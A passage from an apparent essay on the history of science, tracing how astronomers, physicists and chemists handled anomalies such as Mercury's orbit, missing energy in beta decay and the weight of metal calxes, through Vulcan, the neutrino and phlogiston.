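Observers found no planet at the total eclipses of 1860, 1868 and 1869, but two respected American astronomers reported seeing one during the eclipse of 29 July 1878. James Watson, who had discovered many asteroids, observed from a railway stop in Wyoming. He had memorised the brighter stars near the Sun, and during the eclipse, which lasted less than three minutes, he saw a reddish object he could not identify. He also saw a second object, which he first took for a known star. Lewis Swift, a discoverer of comets, observed from Denver and reported an unknown star close to a known one.

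The two reports seemed to support each other at first. But when Watson and Swift corrected their figures, the positions no longer matched, so their reports together implied four new planets. Watson's telescope had no proper scales for reading positions, so he had fixed cardboard circles to it and marked them in pencil, hurriedly and in near darkness. Christian Peters, a rival of Watson's, argued that the errors of this method were large enough for both of Watson's objects to be ordinary stars in the constellation Cancer, and most astronomers came to agree.

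Even if the objects Watson and Swift reported had been real, they would not have explained Mercury's motion. Both men described objects of about the fifth magnitude, which are faint to the naked eye, but Le Verrier had calculated that a single planet massive enough to account for that motion would be brighter than Mercury.

Watson continued the search, spending thousands of dollars of his own money on an underground observatory in Wisconsin with a long tube that was supposed to let him see Vulcan in daylight. He died in 1880 before it was ready. His successor, Edward Holden, finished it but never saw a star through it. After searching during the eclipse of 1883, Holden declared that Vulcan did not exist.

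Photography made the search much less dependent on hurried observers. The Lick Observatory in California built a camera with four tubes to cover a long strip of sky on both sides of the eclipsed Sun. Clouds spoiled much of the work in 1901. In 1905 the observatory sent similar cameras to Labrador, Spain and Egypt, but cloud and dust interfered. In 1908, on Flint Island in the Pacific, the cameras recorded 300 stars down to the ninth magnitude, and the astronomers identified every one as a known star. The observatory's director, W. W. Campbell, considered the search over. The photographs ruled out any planet heavy enough to matter, but a swarm of very small bodies could have gone undetected.

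### Blaming the Sun, dust or the law of gravity

While some astronomers looked for Vulcan, others tried to explain Mercury's motion without it. One possibility was that the Sun bulges slightly at its equator. The extra matter would act like a ring close to the Sun and rotate Mercury's orbit. In 1895 Newcomb calculated that, to explain the motion, the Sun's outline would have to be out of round by a little more than half an arcsecond. German observers had measured the outline repeatedly around the transits of Venus in 1874 and 1882. They found the Sun very slightly narrower at the equator than from pole to pole, by less than their measurement error, so the bulge was not there.

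Newcomb also tested Le Verrier's ring against the orbit of Venus. Matter circling near the common plane of the planets would gradually shift the plane of Venus's orbit in one direction, but observations suggested a small shift in the opposite direction, which only matter on more steeply tilted orbits could produce. He doubted, too, that so much material could reflect so little light, and he judged the hypothesis untenable.

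In *A Suggestion in the Theory of Mercury* (1894), the astronomer Asaph Hall proposed changing the law of gravity instead, so that gravity weakens with distance as 1/r^(2+δ) rather than 1/r². For a nearly circular orbit, the angle from perihelion to the farthest point is then π/√(1 − δ) instead of π, so the perihelion advances by about πδ in each orbit. To get 43 arcseconds a century for Mercury, Hall needed δ = 0.00000016.

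Hall chose this value of δ to fit Mercury, so its agreement with Mercury was no evidence for it. But because δ applies to every orbit, it also implied advances for other bodies. Hall remarked that any departure from Newton's law would probably show first in fast-moving bodies such as Mercury and the Moon. The advance is about 0.104 arcseconds per orbit for every planet, so Mars, which orbits the Sun 53 times a century, should show an extra 5.5 arcseconds per century. Newcomb had found a small unexplained advance for Mars and thought Hall's law matched it well. In 1895 he was willing to accept the law provisionally.

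Hall's law would turn the Moon's orbit by an extra 139 arcseconds a century, because the Moon circles the Earth about 1,337 times in that period. Sheehan and Misch report that the law's consequences for the Moon's motion were unacceptable. Astronomers could reject Hall's proposal cleanly because it was simple and exact.

The German astronomer Hugo von Seeliger returned to unseen matter, proposing that the gravity of flattened dust clouds around the Sun turns Mercury's orbit. Astronomers attributed the zodiacal light, a faint glow along the path of the planets on dark nights, to sunlight reflecting off such dust. Unlike Vulcan, the dust existed, but nobody knew whether there was enough of it or whether it lay in the right places. Newcomb had pointed out in 1895 that dust spread around a planet's own path turns the orbit backwards, so the result depends on how the dust is arranged. Seeliger's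 account nevertheless persuaded Newcomb that Newton's law could survive.

Seeliger's proposal was probably the best attempt to rescue Newton's theory and the hardest to refute, because he could adjust the clouds to fit the motions he wanted to explain, and no telescope could measure their mass. Erwin Freundlich, a young astronomer who worked with Einstein, attacked the proposal in 1915 and argued that Newton's theory could not provide a satisfactory explanation.

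### Forty-three arcseconds without adjustment

Einstein presented his explanation to the Prussian Academy of Sciences on 18 November 1915. In general relativity, mass curves space and time, and planets follow paths through the curved region. Close to the Sun these paths differ slightly from Newton's ellipses. Janssen and Renn (2021), in *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury*, translate the paper, whose result is equivalent to an extra advance in each orbit, in radians, of

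Δφ = 6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²))

Here G is Newton's gravitational constant, M the mass of the Sun, c the speed of light, a the planet's mean distance and e its eccentricity, which measures how elongated the orbit is. For Mercury the calculation runs as follows:

1. GM/c² is about 1,477 metres. Multiplying by 6π gives about 27,840 metres.
2. With a = 57.91 billion metres and e = 0.2056, a(1 − e²) is about 55.46 billion metres.
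3. Dividing the first length by the second gives 5.02 × 10⁻⁷ radians per orbit. One radian is 206,265 arcseconds, so this is 0.1035 arcseconds.
4. Mercury completes about 415.2 orbits in a century, and 0.1035 × 415.2 ≈ 43.0 arcseconds.

Le Verrier could choose the mass and distance of his planet, Hall chose δ, and Seeliger chose the arrangement of his dust. Einstein had nothing to choose, because astronomers and physicists had already measured every quantity in his formula for other purposes. The formula also avoids Hall's difficulty with the Moon. The advance depends on the mass of the central body, and the Earth's mass is so small that the predicted advance of the Moon's orbit is only about 0.06 arcseconds a century.

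Einstein's formula gave 4 arcseconds a century for the Earth and 1 for Mars, but astronomers had reported 11 and 9. He gave the reported figures little weight because both orbits are so nearly circular that their perihelia are hard to locate exactly. A critic could have called this a convenient excuse, especially as Hall's law came closer for Mars. But Einstein could point to Newcomb's published uncertainties, and later measurements agreed with general relativity for Venus and the Earth.

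Two years earlier, in 1913, Einstein had kept a theory that failed on Mercury. He and his friend Michele Besso calculated Mercury's advance from a preliminary version of general relativity. They first got 1,821 arcseconds, because they had used a mass for the Sun ten times too large and the formula squares the mass. With the right mass, the theory gave 18. They looked for other effects that might supply the missing 25 or so, including the Sun's rotation, but that effect was far too small and in the wrong direction. Einstein did not publish the result and went on working on the theory.

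Janssen and Renn think this was perfectly rational, because an advance of 1,800 arcseconds would have refuted the theory, while one that was too small was only a disappointment. Weinstein (2022), in *Einstein and the problem of confirmation by previously known evidence*, offers a more specific reason. Einstein had used the same approximation to check how the theory dealt with rotation, and the check had seemed to succeed, so he probably hoped that further terms would correct the 18 arcseconds. In September 1915 he found a mistake in the rotation check. He soon abandoned the theory's equations, and later gave the 18 arcseconds as one of his reasons.

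Astronomers had known about Mercury's anomaly for more than half a century when Einstein explained it, so a sceptic could want his theory tested on something new. His 1915 paper predicted that starlight passing the edge of the Sun would bend by 1.7 arcseconds, twice his earlier figure. The Lick astronomers rebuilt one of their Vulcan cameras to look for this bending, but clouds blocked their view in 1914 and their 1918 results were inconclusive. British expeditions measured the bending during the eclipse of May 1919, and their results agreed with Einstein's prediction.

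### Lowell's Planet X

Percival Lowell's search for a planet beyond Neptune shows that an explanation may be wrong even when astronomers find something near the place it predicted. Lowell set out to explain discrepancies in Uranus's motion that were hardly larger than the uncertainty of the observations. In 1915 he published a prediction of a "Planet X" with about seven times Earth's mass. His equations allowed two positions, on roughly opposite sides of the sky.

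Tombaugh was photographing the zodiac when he found Pluto in 1930, about six degrees from one of Lowell's two opposite predicted positions. *Time* magazine (1930) reported in *Science: Percival? Cronos?* that Lowell had predicted the new planet. The match was less impressive than it sounded, because a random point along the zodiac has about one chance in fifteen of falling within six degrees of either position. Galle found Neptune within one degree of Le Verrier's predicted position, which had about one chance in 180 of happening at random.

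Pluto was also suspiciously faint, and it lacked the visible disc that a planet of seven Earth masses should have shown. Astronomers could not measure its mass accurately until 1978, when James Christy discovered its moon Charon. From Charon's orbit, they calculated that Pluto has only about 0.2 per cent of the Earth's mass, roughly a three-thousandth of what Lowell's calculation required. In 1993 Myles Standish, of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, recalculated the motion of Uranus using a mass for Neptune from the Voyager 2 spacecraft, which was about half a per cent lower than the old value. This removed the remaining irregularities that people had hoped to explain with another planet.

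## How did physicists come to accept the neutrino before anyone detected it?

In December 1930 the Austrian physicist Wolfgang Pauli proposed an unseen particle for much the same reason that Le Verrier had proposed unseen planets. Measurements conflicted with a trusted law, in this case the conservation of energy, and something undetected could make up the difference. Physicists didn't detect the particle, now called the neutrino, until 1956, but by then they had been using the idea in their work for about twenty years.

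### Electrons with the wrong energies

In beta decay, a radioactive nucleus emits an electron and becomes the nucleus of a different element. Early in the twentieth century, physicists thought that nothing else came out. *The Weak Force* (2009) shows why the electron should then have a fixed energy. For a nucleus at rest,

T_e ≈ (M_i − M_f − m_e)c²

where T_e is the electron's kinetic energy, M_i and M_f are the masses of the nucleus before and after the decay, m_e is the mass of the electron and c is the speed of light. (The nucleus recoils, but it is so heavy that it takes almost none of the energy.) Everything on the right is the same for all nuclei of one kind, so their electrons should all emerge with the same energy. Alpha particles, the helium nuclei that some radioactive substances emit, do behave in this way.

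Early experiments seemed to show that the electrons emitted in beta decay had a single energy. Physicists assumed that a beam of electrons with a single energy would weaken exponentially as it passed through metal, so when they observed exponential weakening, they took it as evidence of a single energy. Franklin, in *The Prehistory of the Neutrino*, points out that this argument was circular. In 1909, William Wilson tested the assumption by selecting electrons of one energy, and found that the beam weakened linearly with the thickness of the metal. The exponential curve comes from a mixture of energies.

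In 1914 in Berlin, James Chadwick measured the electrons from radium B and radium C, old names for isotopes of lead and bismuth. Other researchers had recorded such electrons on photographic plates and seen sharp lines, each corresponding to one energy. Chadwick used an electrical counter and found electrons of every energy over a wide range, with only four lines standing out. He wrote to Ernest Rutherford that he could not find "the ghost of a line" with the counter and had probably made a silly mistake.

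Lise Meitner, also in Berlin, defended the single energy. In 1922 she argued that Chadwick's apparatus was too coarse to separate the lines, and that the electrons started out with equal energies but lost different amounts on their way out. They might collide with other electrons in the atom or radiate energy in its electric field, or gamma rays from the nucleus might knock out additional electrons of various energies. Charles Ellis and William Wooster, at Cambridge, replied in 1925. Radium E, another isotope of bismuth, has a continuous spectrum but emits no gamma rays, so gamma rays could not explain its spectrum. Collisions would have released several electrons per decay, but experiments had found only one.

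Ellis and Wooster also devised a test for all such losses at once. They would put radium E in a calorimeter, a thick-walled container that absorbs the electrons, and measure the heat. Any energy that an electron lost on its way out of the atom would still warm the container. The heat per decay would therefore be at least the maximum energy in the spectrum if every decay released the same energy, but would equal the average if the electrons already had different energies when they left the nucleus.

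The experiment was difficult because radium E decays into polonium, which is also radioactive and gives off heat. But half of a radium E sample decays in about five days, while half of a polonium sample takes about 139, so Ellis and Wooster could separate the two sources of heat by measuring how the total changed over time. They published the result in 1927 in *The average energy of disintegration of radium E*. The figures below, from Franklin, are in electronvolts (eV). One electronvolt is the energy an electron gains when it is accelerated through one volt.

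| | Energy per decay (eV) |
|---|---|
| Maximum of the spectrum | 1,050,000 |
| Average of the spectrum | 390,000 ± 60,000 |
| Heat, Ellis and Wooster (1927) | 344,000 ± 40,000 |
| Heat, Meitner and Orthmann (1930) | 337,000 ± 20,000 |

The measured heat was about 700,000 eV too low for Meitner's explanation, a gap more than seventeen times the stated uncertainty. *James Chadwick* (2020) notes that her explanation could still hold if gamma rays had escaped from the calorimeter unobserved, taking the missing energy with them. Meitner and Wilhelm Orthmann repeated the measurement with better equipment, and Meitner also established that no gamma rays were involved. She wrote to Ellis that he was completely right, and added, "But I do not understand this result at all." Meitner gave up her explanation after testing it, whereas Le Verrier had responded to Vulcan's missed transits by adjusting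 its orbit.

### Bohr's law and Pauli's particle

About two thirds of the available energy was now missing from the average decay of radium E. Niels Bohr suggested that energy is conserved only on average in such processes, and that a single decay can gain or lose some. This was reasonable at the time, because quantum mechanics had already replaced older laws inside the atom, and the nucleus is far smaller. Brown's *The idea of the neutrino* explains that physicists also had other reasons to think they misunderstood the nucleus. They believed it consisted of protons and electrons, but quantum theory implied that nothing could confine a particle as light as an electron in so small a space.

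In his *Open letter to the group of radioactive people*, dated 4 December 1930 and addressed to physicists meeting in Tübingen, Pauli proposed as a "desperate remedy" that the nucleus emits a neutral particle along with the electron. In his proposal, the two particles' energies always add up to the same total, so the electron can have any energy up to a maximum. He gave the new particle the same spin as the electron, a similar mass, at most a hundredth of the proton's, and perhaps ten times a gamma ray's power to penetrate matter. He admitted that the idea seemed improbable, because someone would probably have seen such particles already. Lahav and Massimi misdate the proposal to 1933, when he first put it forward for publication, at the Solvay conference in Brussels.

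Pauli wanted to explain a second anomaly, the spin of the nitrogen-14 nucleus. Spin is a particle's built-in angular momentum, and protons and electrons each have a spin of ½. The total spin of a group of such particles is a whole number only if there is an even number of them. Physicists thought that the nitrogen-14 nucleus contained 14 protons and 7 electrons, 21 particles in all, but its measured spin was 1. Pauli supposed that the nucleus also contained his particles. Seven of them would bring the total to 28 and allow a spin of 1.

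This looked like strong independent support, since nitrogen-14 does not undergo beta decay. But the explanation was wrong, so anyone who believed in Pauli's particle in 1931 because of nitrogen was right for the wrong reason. In 1932 Chadwick discovered the neutron, a neutral particle about as heavy as the proton, and physicists gradually accepted that nitrogen-14 contains seven protons and seven neutrons, with no electrons or neutrinos. Arns (2001), in *Detecting the Neutrino*, remarks that neither Bohr nor Pauli realized at first that the problems required two separate remedies.

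Spin still favoured the neutrino, but for a different reason. In beta decay, a neutron turns into a proton and an electron, and all three particles have spin ½. Angular momentum is conserved only if the decay also produces another spin-½ particle, such as the neutrino. Physicists who rejected the neutrino now had to give up conservation of angular momentum as well as conservation of energy.

### Where the spectrum stops

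Pauli thought the high-energy end of the spectrum would decide between him and Bohr. If energy is conserved only on average, a few electrons should come out with very high energies, and the spectrum should tail off without a definite end. If the electron and a neutrino share a fixed total energy, no electron can have more than that total, and the spectrum must stop there.

In mid-1933 Ellis and Nevill Mott proposed that the beta spectrum does have an upper limit, exactly equal to the difference in energy between the original nucleus and the final one. Thorium C, another isotope of bismuth, provides a check because it can reach the same final nucleus by beta decay followed by alpha decay, or by the same decays in the opposite order. On modern values, the first route releases 2.25 + 8.95 million eV and the second 6.21 + 5.00 million eV, including the gamma rays that accompany the second route's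 beta decay. Both totals are about 11.2 million eV, but they agree only if each beta decay is counted at its maximum energy.

Ellis and Mott saw that this was awkward for Bohr. If the maximum is the true energy difference, electrons emerge with that much or less, so energy is not conserved even on average. Bohr's supporters would have had to accept that beta decay destroys energy and never creates it. Pauli objected at the Solvay conference in October 1933 that such a process could not run backwards in time. He also saw no reason why electric charge should be strictly conserved but not energy.

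These arguments did not end the dispute. At a 1934 conference in London, Guido Beck and Kurt Sitte's theory, which gave up energy conservation, received as much time as its main rival.

### Fermi's theory

That rival was Enrico Fermi's theory. Fermi had given the neutrino its name, Italian for "little neutral one", to distinguish it from Chadwick's neutron. He published the theory in Italian at the end of 1933, after the journal *Nature* had rejected a version, and in more detail in 1934. In his theory, a neutron in the nucleus changes into a proton and creates an electron and a neutrino at that moment, much as an atom creates the light it emits. Neither particle was in the nucleus beforehand, so Fermi dropped Pauli's original idea that nuclei contain neutrinos.

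The theory also predicts how many electrons have each energy. In its simplest form, for a massless neutrino and ignoring the electrical pull of the nucleus, the number of electrons with momentum between p and p + dp is

N(p) dp ∝ p² (Q − T)² dp

Here Q is the total energy the two particles share, T is the electron's kinetic energy, and Q − T is what remains for the neutrino. The number falls to zero when T reaches Q, as Pauli's argument required. A neutrino with mass would change the shape of the curve near T = Q, so physicists could estimate its mass from the spectrum before anyone had detected it. Ellis reported in 1934 that W. J. Henderson's measurements pointed to a mass of zero.

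Other physicists quickly drew further consequences from the theory. *First steps towards understanding neutrinos* (Vissani, 2024) describes two that Gian Carlo Wick derived in March 1934. The first was that some nuclei should emit positrons, the positively charged counterparts of electrons, as Irène and Frédéric Joliot-Curie had just observed. The second was a new prediction that a nucleus could absorb one of its own atom's electrons and emit only a neutrino. Pauli had introduced the neutrino to explain the energies of electrons emitted by nuclei, but in this process the nucleus emits no electron. James Allen observed this process clearly in 1942.

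### A thousand light years of solid matter

In April 1934, Hans Bethe and Rudolf Peierls used Fermi's theory to work out whether anyone could detect a neutrino. The theory implied that beta decay can run in reverse, so a neutrino striking a proton would occasionally produce a neutron and a positron. Because the same interaction governs both processes, they could estimate how often this would happen. The cross-section, the effective target area a proton presents to a neutrino, came out below 10⁻⁴⁴ square centimetres. A neutrino would on average cross 10¹⁶ kilometres of solid matter, about a thousand light years, before reacting. They concluded that it was "absolutely impossible" to observe such reactions with neutrinos from nuclear decays.

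It is usually suspicious when people defend an unseen object by explaining why nobody can see it. Le Verrier, for example, had replaced a planet with a ring of small bodies partly because people should have noticed a planet. But Bethe and Peierls had derived the neutrino's elusiveness from a theory that already accounted for beta decay, rather than proposing it to excuse failed searches. Their derivation also gave a number that a sufficiently sensitive experiment could contradict. In 1949 the American physicist Luis Alvarez wrote that if an experiment showed the cross-section was below 10⁻⁴⁵ square centimetres, physicists would have to re-examine the whole theory and quite possibly discard it.

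In *Fermi postulates the beta-decay theory*, Bethe recalled that he and Peierls had correctly identified the only way to observe a neutrino but had been wrong to think nobody ever would. They had not foreseen nuclear reactors, which produce neutrinos in enormous numbers.

### The experiment that seemed to favour Bohr

In early 1936 the American physicist Robert Shankland reported an experiment on collisions between gamma rays and electrons. If every collision conserves energy and momentum, the scattered ray and the struck electron should fly off at the same time and at matching angles. Shankland did not find such pairs. Science News (1936) ran the headline *Atomic Physics Must Discard Conservation of Energy Law*.

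Paul Dirac, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, noted that Shankland's result fitted a theory Bohr had proposed with Hendrik Kramers and John Slater in 1924, in which energy is conserved only on average. Peierls (1936), in *Interpretation of Shankland's Experiment*, agreed that physicists would have to give up energy conservation if the evidence was sound, but only on the assumption that the missing energy was not escaping in some unknown form. Pauli had rejected that assumption for beta decay.

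Physicists settled the question within a few months. In October, The Spectator (1936) reported that English, Danish and German teams had each repeated the experiment and that all three disagreed with Shankland. By then Bohr had withdrawn his doubts about energy conservation in print, and Brown credits Fermi's theory with changing his mind. Popper allowed defenders to dismiss a single measurement that nobody could repeat, and Shankland's was one, but physicists checked it rather than assuming it was wrong.

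Over the next decade, experimenters also measured how nuclei recoil after beta decay, and the recoils were consistent with an unseen particle carrying away momentum. A determined sceptic could still reply that a process that violates conservation of energy might also violate conservation of momentum. In a 1948 review of the evidence, H. Richard Crane wrote that almost every physicist in the field found the neutrino useful for thinking about beta decay, but that not all of them would say they believed in it. He thought the mystery would remain until someone detected a neutrino away from the nucleus that had emitted it.

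### Cowan and Reines

Frederick Reines and Clyde Cowan, of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, first planned to use an atomic bomb as their source of neutrinos. They would set off a 20-kiloton explosion about 40 metres from a deep shaft and drop a detector down the shaft so that it was in free fall when the shock passed. Work on the shaft had begun when they realized, in 1952, that they could use a reactor instead. A reactor produces fewer neutrinos at any moment, but they could run the experiment for months.

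Their first attempt, at the Hanford reactor in Washington State in 1953, gave 2.55 ± 0.15 counts a minute with the reactor on and 2.14 ± 0.13 with it off. The difference, 0.41 ± 0.20, was only twice its uncertainty. News reports announced the detection of the neutrino, but Cowan wrote in the laboratory notebook that they had "not proved anything."

They rebuilt the experiment at the Savannah River reactor in South Carolina, underground, with eleven metres of concrete between the detector and the reactor core. Two tanks held 200 litres of water each, with dissolved cadmium chloride. They sat between three larger tanks of a liquid that flashes when gamma rays pass through it. A neutrino that reacted in the water would leave two signals:

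1. The positron meets an electron almost at once. Both disappear and produce two gamma rays of 511,000 eV, which fly off in opposite directions.
2. The neutron drifts through the water for 3 to 10 millionths of a second until a cadmium nucleus absorbs it and releases gamma rays with a total of about 9 million eV.

Few other events produce this pair of flashes with the right energies and the right delay. Reines and Cowan counted 2.88 ± 0.22 pairs an hour above the background, then changed the apparatus to see whether the signal responded as a neutrino signal should. When they replaced some of the ordinary water with heavy water, which contains fewer target protons, the rate fell in proportion. Adding cadmium shortened the delay between the flashes. Extra shielding against stray neutrons and gamma rays from the reactor did not change the rate. On 14 June 1956 they telegraphed Pauli that they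 had definitely detected neutrinos.

The telegram also claimed good agreement with the predicted cross-section of 6 × 10⁻⁴⁴ square centimetres, but the evidence for this was much weaker than the evidence for the detection. In 1957 physicists discovered that beta decay distinguishes between left and right, which roughly doubled the predicted value. When Reines and Cowan published a full analysis of the same data in 1960, their measured value had also doubled, to 12 × 10⁻⁴⁴, with a range from 8 to 19. Arns found that in 1956 they did not yet know how efficiently their detector caught neutrons, so they could not have calculated a reliable cross-section. The changing numbers troubled some physicists, but the detection rested on the paired flashes and the checks. In 1964 Reines and Frank Nezrick used a better detector and measured (9.4 ± 1.3) × 10⁻⁴⁴, against a prediction of (10.7 ± 0.7) × 10⁻⁴⁴.

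No other group detected reactor neutrinos until 1980, but most physicists had needed little persuading. Physics Today's *The Small Neutral One* (1956) described the existing theoretical support as powerful and the indirect evidence as persuasive.

### Too few neutrinos from the Sun

Once physicists accepted the neutrino, they could use it to study other things, and it soon led to a new anomaly. The nuclear reactions that power the Sun emit neutrinos. In the 1960s the chemist Raymond Davis set out to count them with a method that Alvarez had analysed, in which a neutrino turns an atom of chlorine into radioactive argon. Davis had found nothing with an early 3,800-litre tank, but it could only have detected a flux at least about 15,000 times the one he eventually measured. A reviewer told him that such an insensitive experiment had no bearing on whether neutrinos existed.

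Davis then filled a tank in a South Dakota gold mine with about 380,000 litres of dry-cleaning fluid, which is rich in chlorine. John Bahcall's model of the Sun implied that neutrinos would create about three argon atoms in the tank every two days, but Davis found about one. The shortfall persisted for decades, and there were three possible explanations.

Davis's experiment could have been at fault, since he was looking for a few dozen atoms in hundreds of tonnes of liquid. He added known amounts of argon to the tank and showed that he could recover them. Detectors in Japan, Russia and Italy, which worked on different principles, later found too few neutrinos as well.

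An error in the solar model was another obvious explanation. Most of the neutrinos that Davis could detect come from a rare reaction whose rate depends on roughly the 25th power of the temperature at the Sun's centre, so a centre about 4% cooler would have cut their number to a third. But astronomers who studied vibrations of the Sun's surface, which depend on conditions inside it, found that the model described the interior very well. A cooler Sun also could not explain why the shortfall differed between detectors.

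The remaining possibility was that the theory of the neutrino was wrong. Neutrinos come in three types, and Davis's tank could detect only the electron type, which is the only type the Sun produces. Bruno Pontecorvo had suggested in the late 1960s that neutrinos might change type on the way to Earth. This would require them to have mass, but they were massless in the standard theory of particles.

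The Sudbury Neutrino Observatory, two kilometres underground in Ontario, could test this directly. It held 1,000 tonnes of heavy water, in which it could count two kinds of neutrino reaction. Only an electron neutrino can cause the first, which turns a neutron in the water into a proton and releases an electron. A neutrino of any type can cause the second, which splits a heavy-hydrogen nucleus into a proton and a neutron. Both counts would be low if the Sun was making fewer neutrinos than predicted, but only the first would be low if the neutrinos were changing type.

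In 2002 the Sudbury team reported 1.76 million electron neutrinos per square centimetre per second and 5.09 million neutrinos of all types. Bahcall's solar model predicted 5.05 million. Davis had counted correctly and the model was right, but about two thirds of these neutrinos had changed type before they reached the detector.

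## Why did the repairs to the phlogiston theory fail?

Eighteenth-century chemists also relied on a substance that nobody had isolated. The German chemist Georg Ernst Stahl taught that anything that burns contains phlogiston and gives it off as it burns. Joseph Priestley, an English minister, became one of the theory's main defenders. He wrote in *Experiments Relating to Phlogiston, and the Seeming Conversion of Water into Air* (1783) that Stahl's great discovery was that phlogiston can pass from one substance to another and is the same thing in sulphur, wood and all the metals.

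The theory connected several processes that had seemed unrelated:

- **Burning.** Wood and charcoal release phlogiston into the air, and charcoal leaves little ash because it is nearly all phlogiston.
- **Calcination.** Most metals crumble to a powder, or calx, when someone heats them in air, and rusting is a slower change of the same kind. The metal has lost its phlogiston.
- **Smelting.** Charcoal turns a calx back into metal because it gives the calx phlogiston.
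- **Foul air.** A flame in a closed jar goes out because the air can hold only so much phlogiston. Breathing fouls air in the same way.

Modern chemists also treat burning, rusting and breathing as related, but they think a metal combines with oxygen in calcination, so they call a calx an oxide.

### Why does a calx weigh more than the metal?

If a metal loses phlogiston when it becomes a calx, the calx should be lighter than the metal, but it is heavier. Priestley later found that 24 grains of iron gained about seven and a half grains when he heated it until it would absorb no more.

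One reply was that phlogiston has negative weight. Stewart (2012) attributes this idea to the French chemist Guyton de Morveau in *The Reality of Phlogiston in Great Britain*. Priestley wrote that some chemists called phlogiston "the principle of levity" and that the opinion had had "great patrons", but he did not name them. Chang says in *The Hidden History of Phlogiston* that only a few people held this view.

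Chemists proposed that phlogiston has negative weight in order to explain why a metal gets heavier when it loses phlogiston and why a calx gets lighter when it becomes metal again. Those weight changes were therefore not independent evidence for the proposal. It also conflicted with a later repair that identified phlogiston with hydrogen, which has positive weight.

More chemists supposed that during calcination phlogiston leaves the metal and something heavier enters it from the air. The philosopher Philip Kitcher, whose account Chang discusses, considers this far more reasonable than negative weight. But the chemists who held this view had accepted the main point of the phlogiston theory's French critic, Antoine Lavoisier, that metals take something in. They then had to explain what that was, and they disagreed.

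### Air without phlogiston

On 1 August 1774 Priestley heated the red calx of mercury with a burning lens and obtained a gas in which a candle burned with a remarkably vigorous flame. He described his later tests in *Experiments and Observations on Different Kinds of Air* (1775). In March 1775 he put a mouse into two ounce-measures of the gas. He expected a mouse to live for a quarter of an hour in that much ordinary air, but this one lasted half an hour and revived when warmed by the fire. He also mixed the new gas with nitric oxide, which shrinks good air more than bad, and judged the new gas four to five times as good as common air.

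The gas was oxygen. Priestley thought that nitric oxide gives phlogiston to the air it mixes with. He reasoned that the new gas contained less phlogiston than common air because it could take more from nitric oxide, so he named it "dephlogisticated air". *Air and Water* explains that nitrogen, which puts out flames, was "phlogisticated air". Although the names fitted the theory, it had not led him to the gas. Priestley admitted that he might have guessed that an air with less phlogiston would be purer, but said he had had no idea that such an air was possible.

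Lavoisier had heard about the mercury calx from Priestley in Paris in October 1774. He heated it in a small glass retort whose long neck opened under a jar of water, so no gas could escape. In his *Memoir on the Nature of the Principle which Combines with Metals*, he compared the results with and without charcoal.

| | With charcoal | Without charcoal |
|---|---|---|
| Calx | 1 French ounce (576 grains) | 1 French ounce |
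| Time | Up to 45 minutes | 2½ hours |
| Gas collected | 64 cubic inches | 78 cubic inches |
| Effect on a candle | Went out | Burned more brightly |
| Effect on limewater | Turned it cloudy | Almost none |

The gas from Lavoisier's first experiment was carbon dioxide, then called fixed air, and the gas from the second was oxygen. In the second experiment he recovered 522 grains of mercury, so 54 grains had gone into the gas. When he first read the memoir in April 1775, he concluded that metals absorb ordinary air, whole and unchanged. In the version he read in 1778, he corrected this, perhaps because of Priestley's work, and said that metals absorb only the purest portion of the air.

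The second experiment was awkward for the phlogiston theory, because the calx had become metal without charcoal or anything else to supply phlogiston. Henry Cavendish gave the best answer from the phlogiston side in *Experiments on Air* (1784). He accepted that mercury calx is mercury that has absorbed oxygen, and that it has as much phlogiston as the metal. But he thought metals such as lead lose some phlogiston when they become calxes, since heat alone does not turn those calxes back into metal.

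Cavendish also disproved Priestley's conclusion that air is made of nitric acid and earth, with some phlogiston. He took 400 grains of a mercury calx prepared with nitric acid, a rich source of oxygen, and treated it with ammonia, which would have formed a salt with any acid left in it. No salt appeared. A less thoroughly heated sample gave 52 grains of salt, which showed that the test could detect acid. The first sample therefore gave off oxygen although it contained no acid.

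Priestley's names also implied that oxygen and nitrogen are the same air with different amounts of phlogiston. If so, adding phlogiston to oxygen should produce nitrogen. Cavendish found that nearly pure oxygen turned almost entirely into water instead. He concluded that the two gases are distinct substances and that common air is a mixture, about one fifth of it oxygen. He wrote that it would therefore be stricter to say that air gains or loses oxygen than to say that it is dephlogisticated or phlogisticated, but he kept using the older terms because they were convenient.

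### Priestley's jar of phlogiston

Stewart traces the next repair to a 1766 paper in which Cavendish suggested that the flammable gas that metals give off in acid, now called hydrogen, is their phlogiston. The Irish chemist Richard Kirwan revived the idea in 1780. If phlogiston was hydrogen, it had a weight and a volume, and a calx heated in hydrogen should absorb the gas and become metal.

In 1783 Priestley placed red lead, a calx, in a large glass vessel full of hydrogen standing over water, and heated it with his lens. The powder turned black and then became liquid lead, while the water rose to replace the vanishing gas. In his most careful trial, 101 ounce-measures of hydrogen shrank to two, and what remained still burned like hydrogen. When he repeated the experiment in other gases, ammonia also produced lead, but carbon dioxide, nitrogen, oxygen and common air did not.

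Priestley had expected hydrogen to contain phlogiston and something else. Since the lead had absorbed nearly all of the hydrogen, he concluded that it was pure phlogiston. Chang reports that the philosopher Alan Musgrave, who applied Lakatos's criterion to this history, counts the result as a striking success for the phlogiston programme.

But if the calx had only absorbed hydrogen, the metal should have been heavier than the calx. Priestley was sure that it was, but when he tried to check this with lead, as he often did, some of the calx always evaporated. Two years later, in *Experiments and Observations Relating to Air and Water*, he reported a test with iron calx, which did not evaporate. A piece weighing 11½ grains absorbed 7½ ounce-measures of hydrogen. That much hydrogen should have added about a third of a grain to its weight, but the piece became 2½ grains lighter.

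Priestley repeated the experiment over dry mercury, and dew covered the inside of the vessel. The water weighed about as much as the iron had lost. In 1783 he had worked over water, so he could not have noticed any water forming. He also found that hot iron filings eventually stopped giving off hydrogen and started again when he added water. He wrote that he had been "too precipitate" in calling hydrogen pure phlogiston. But he did not give up phlogiston, and argued that the restored iron must have got it from the hydrogen.

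### Two ways to read water

Cavendish had begun exploding hydrogen with air in the summer of 1781. John Warltire had earlier noticed dew after such explosions and thought the closed vessel lost about two grains in weight. Cavendish used a larger vessel and usually found no loss. He then burned about 32 litres of hydrogen with two and a half times as much common air and collected 135 grains of liquid. It had no taste or smell and left no sediment, so he judged it pure water.

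When Cavendish used oxygen instead of common air, the water sometimes contained nitric acid. He suspected that a trace of nitrogen in the oxygen was responsible, so he added more nitrogen to one of two otherwise identical mixtures. The liquid from that mixture was about three times as acidic as the liquid from the other.

Lavoisier concluded that water is a compound of hydrogen and oxygen. Cavendish thought it more likely that both gases were altered forms of water. With W for water and φ for phlogiston, his account was:

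- oxygen = W − φ
- hydrogen = W + φ
- oxygen + hydrogen = (W − φ) + (W + φ) = 2W

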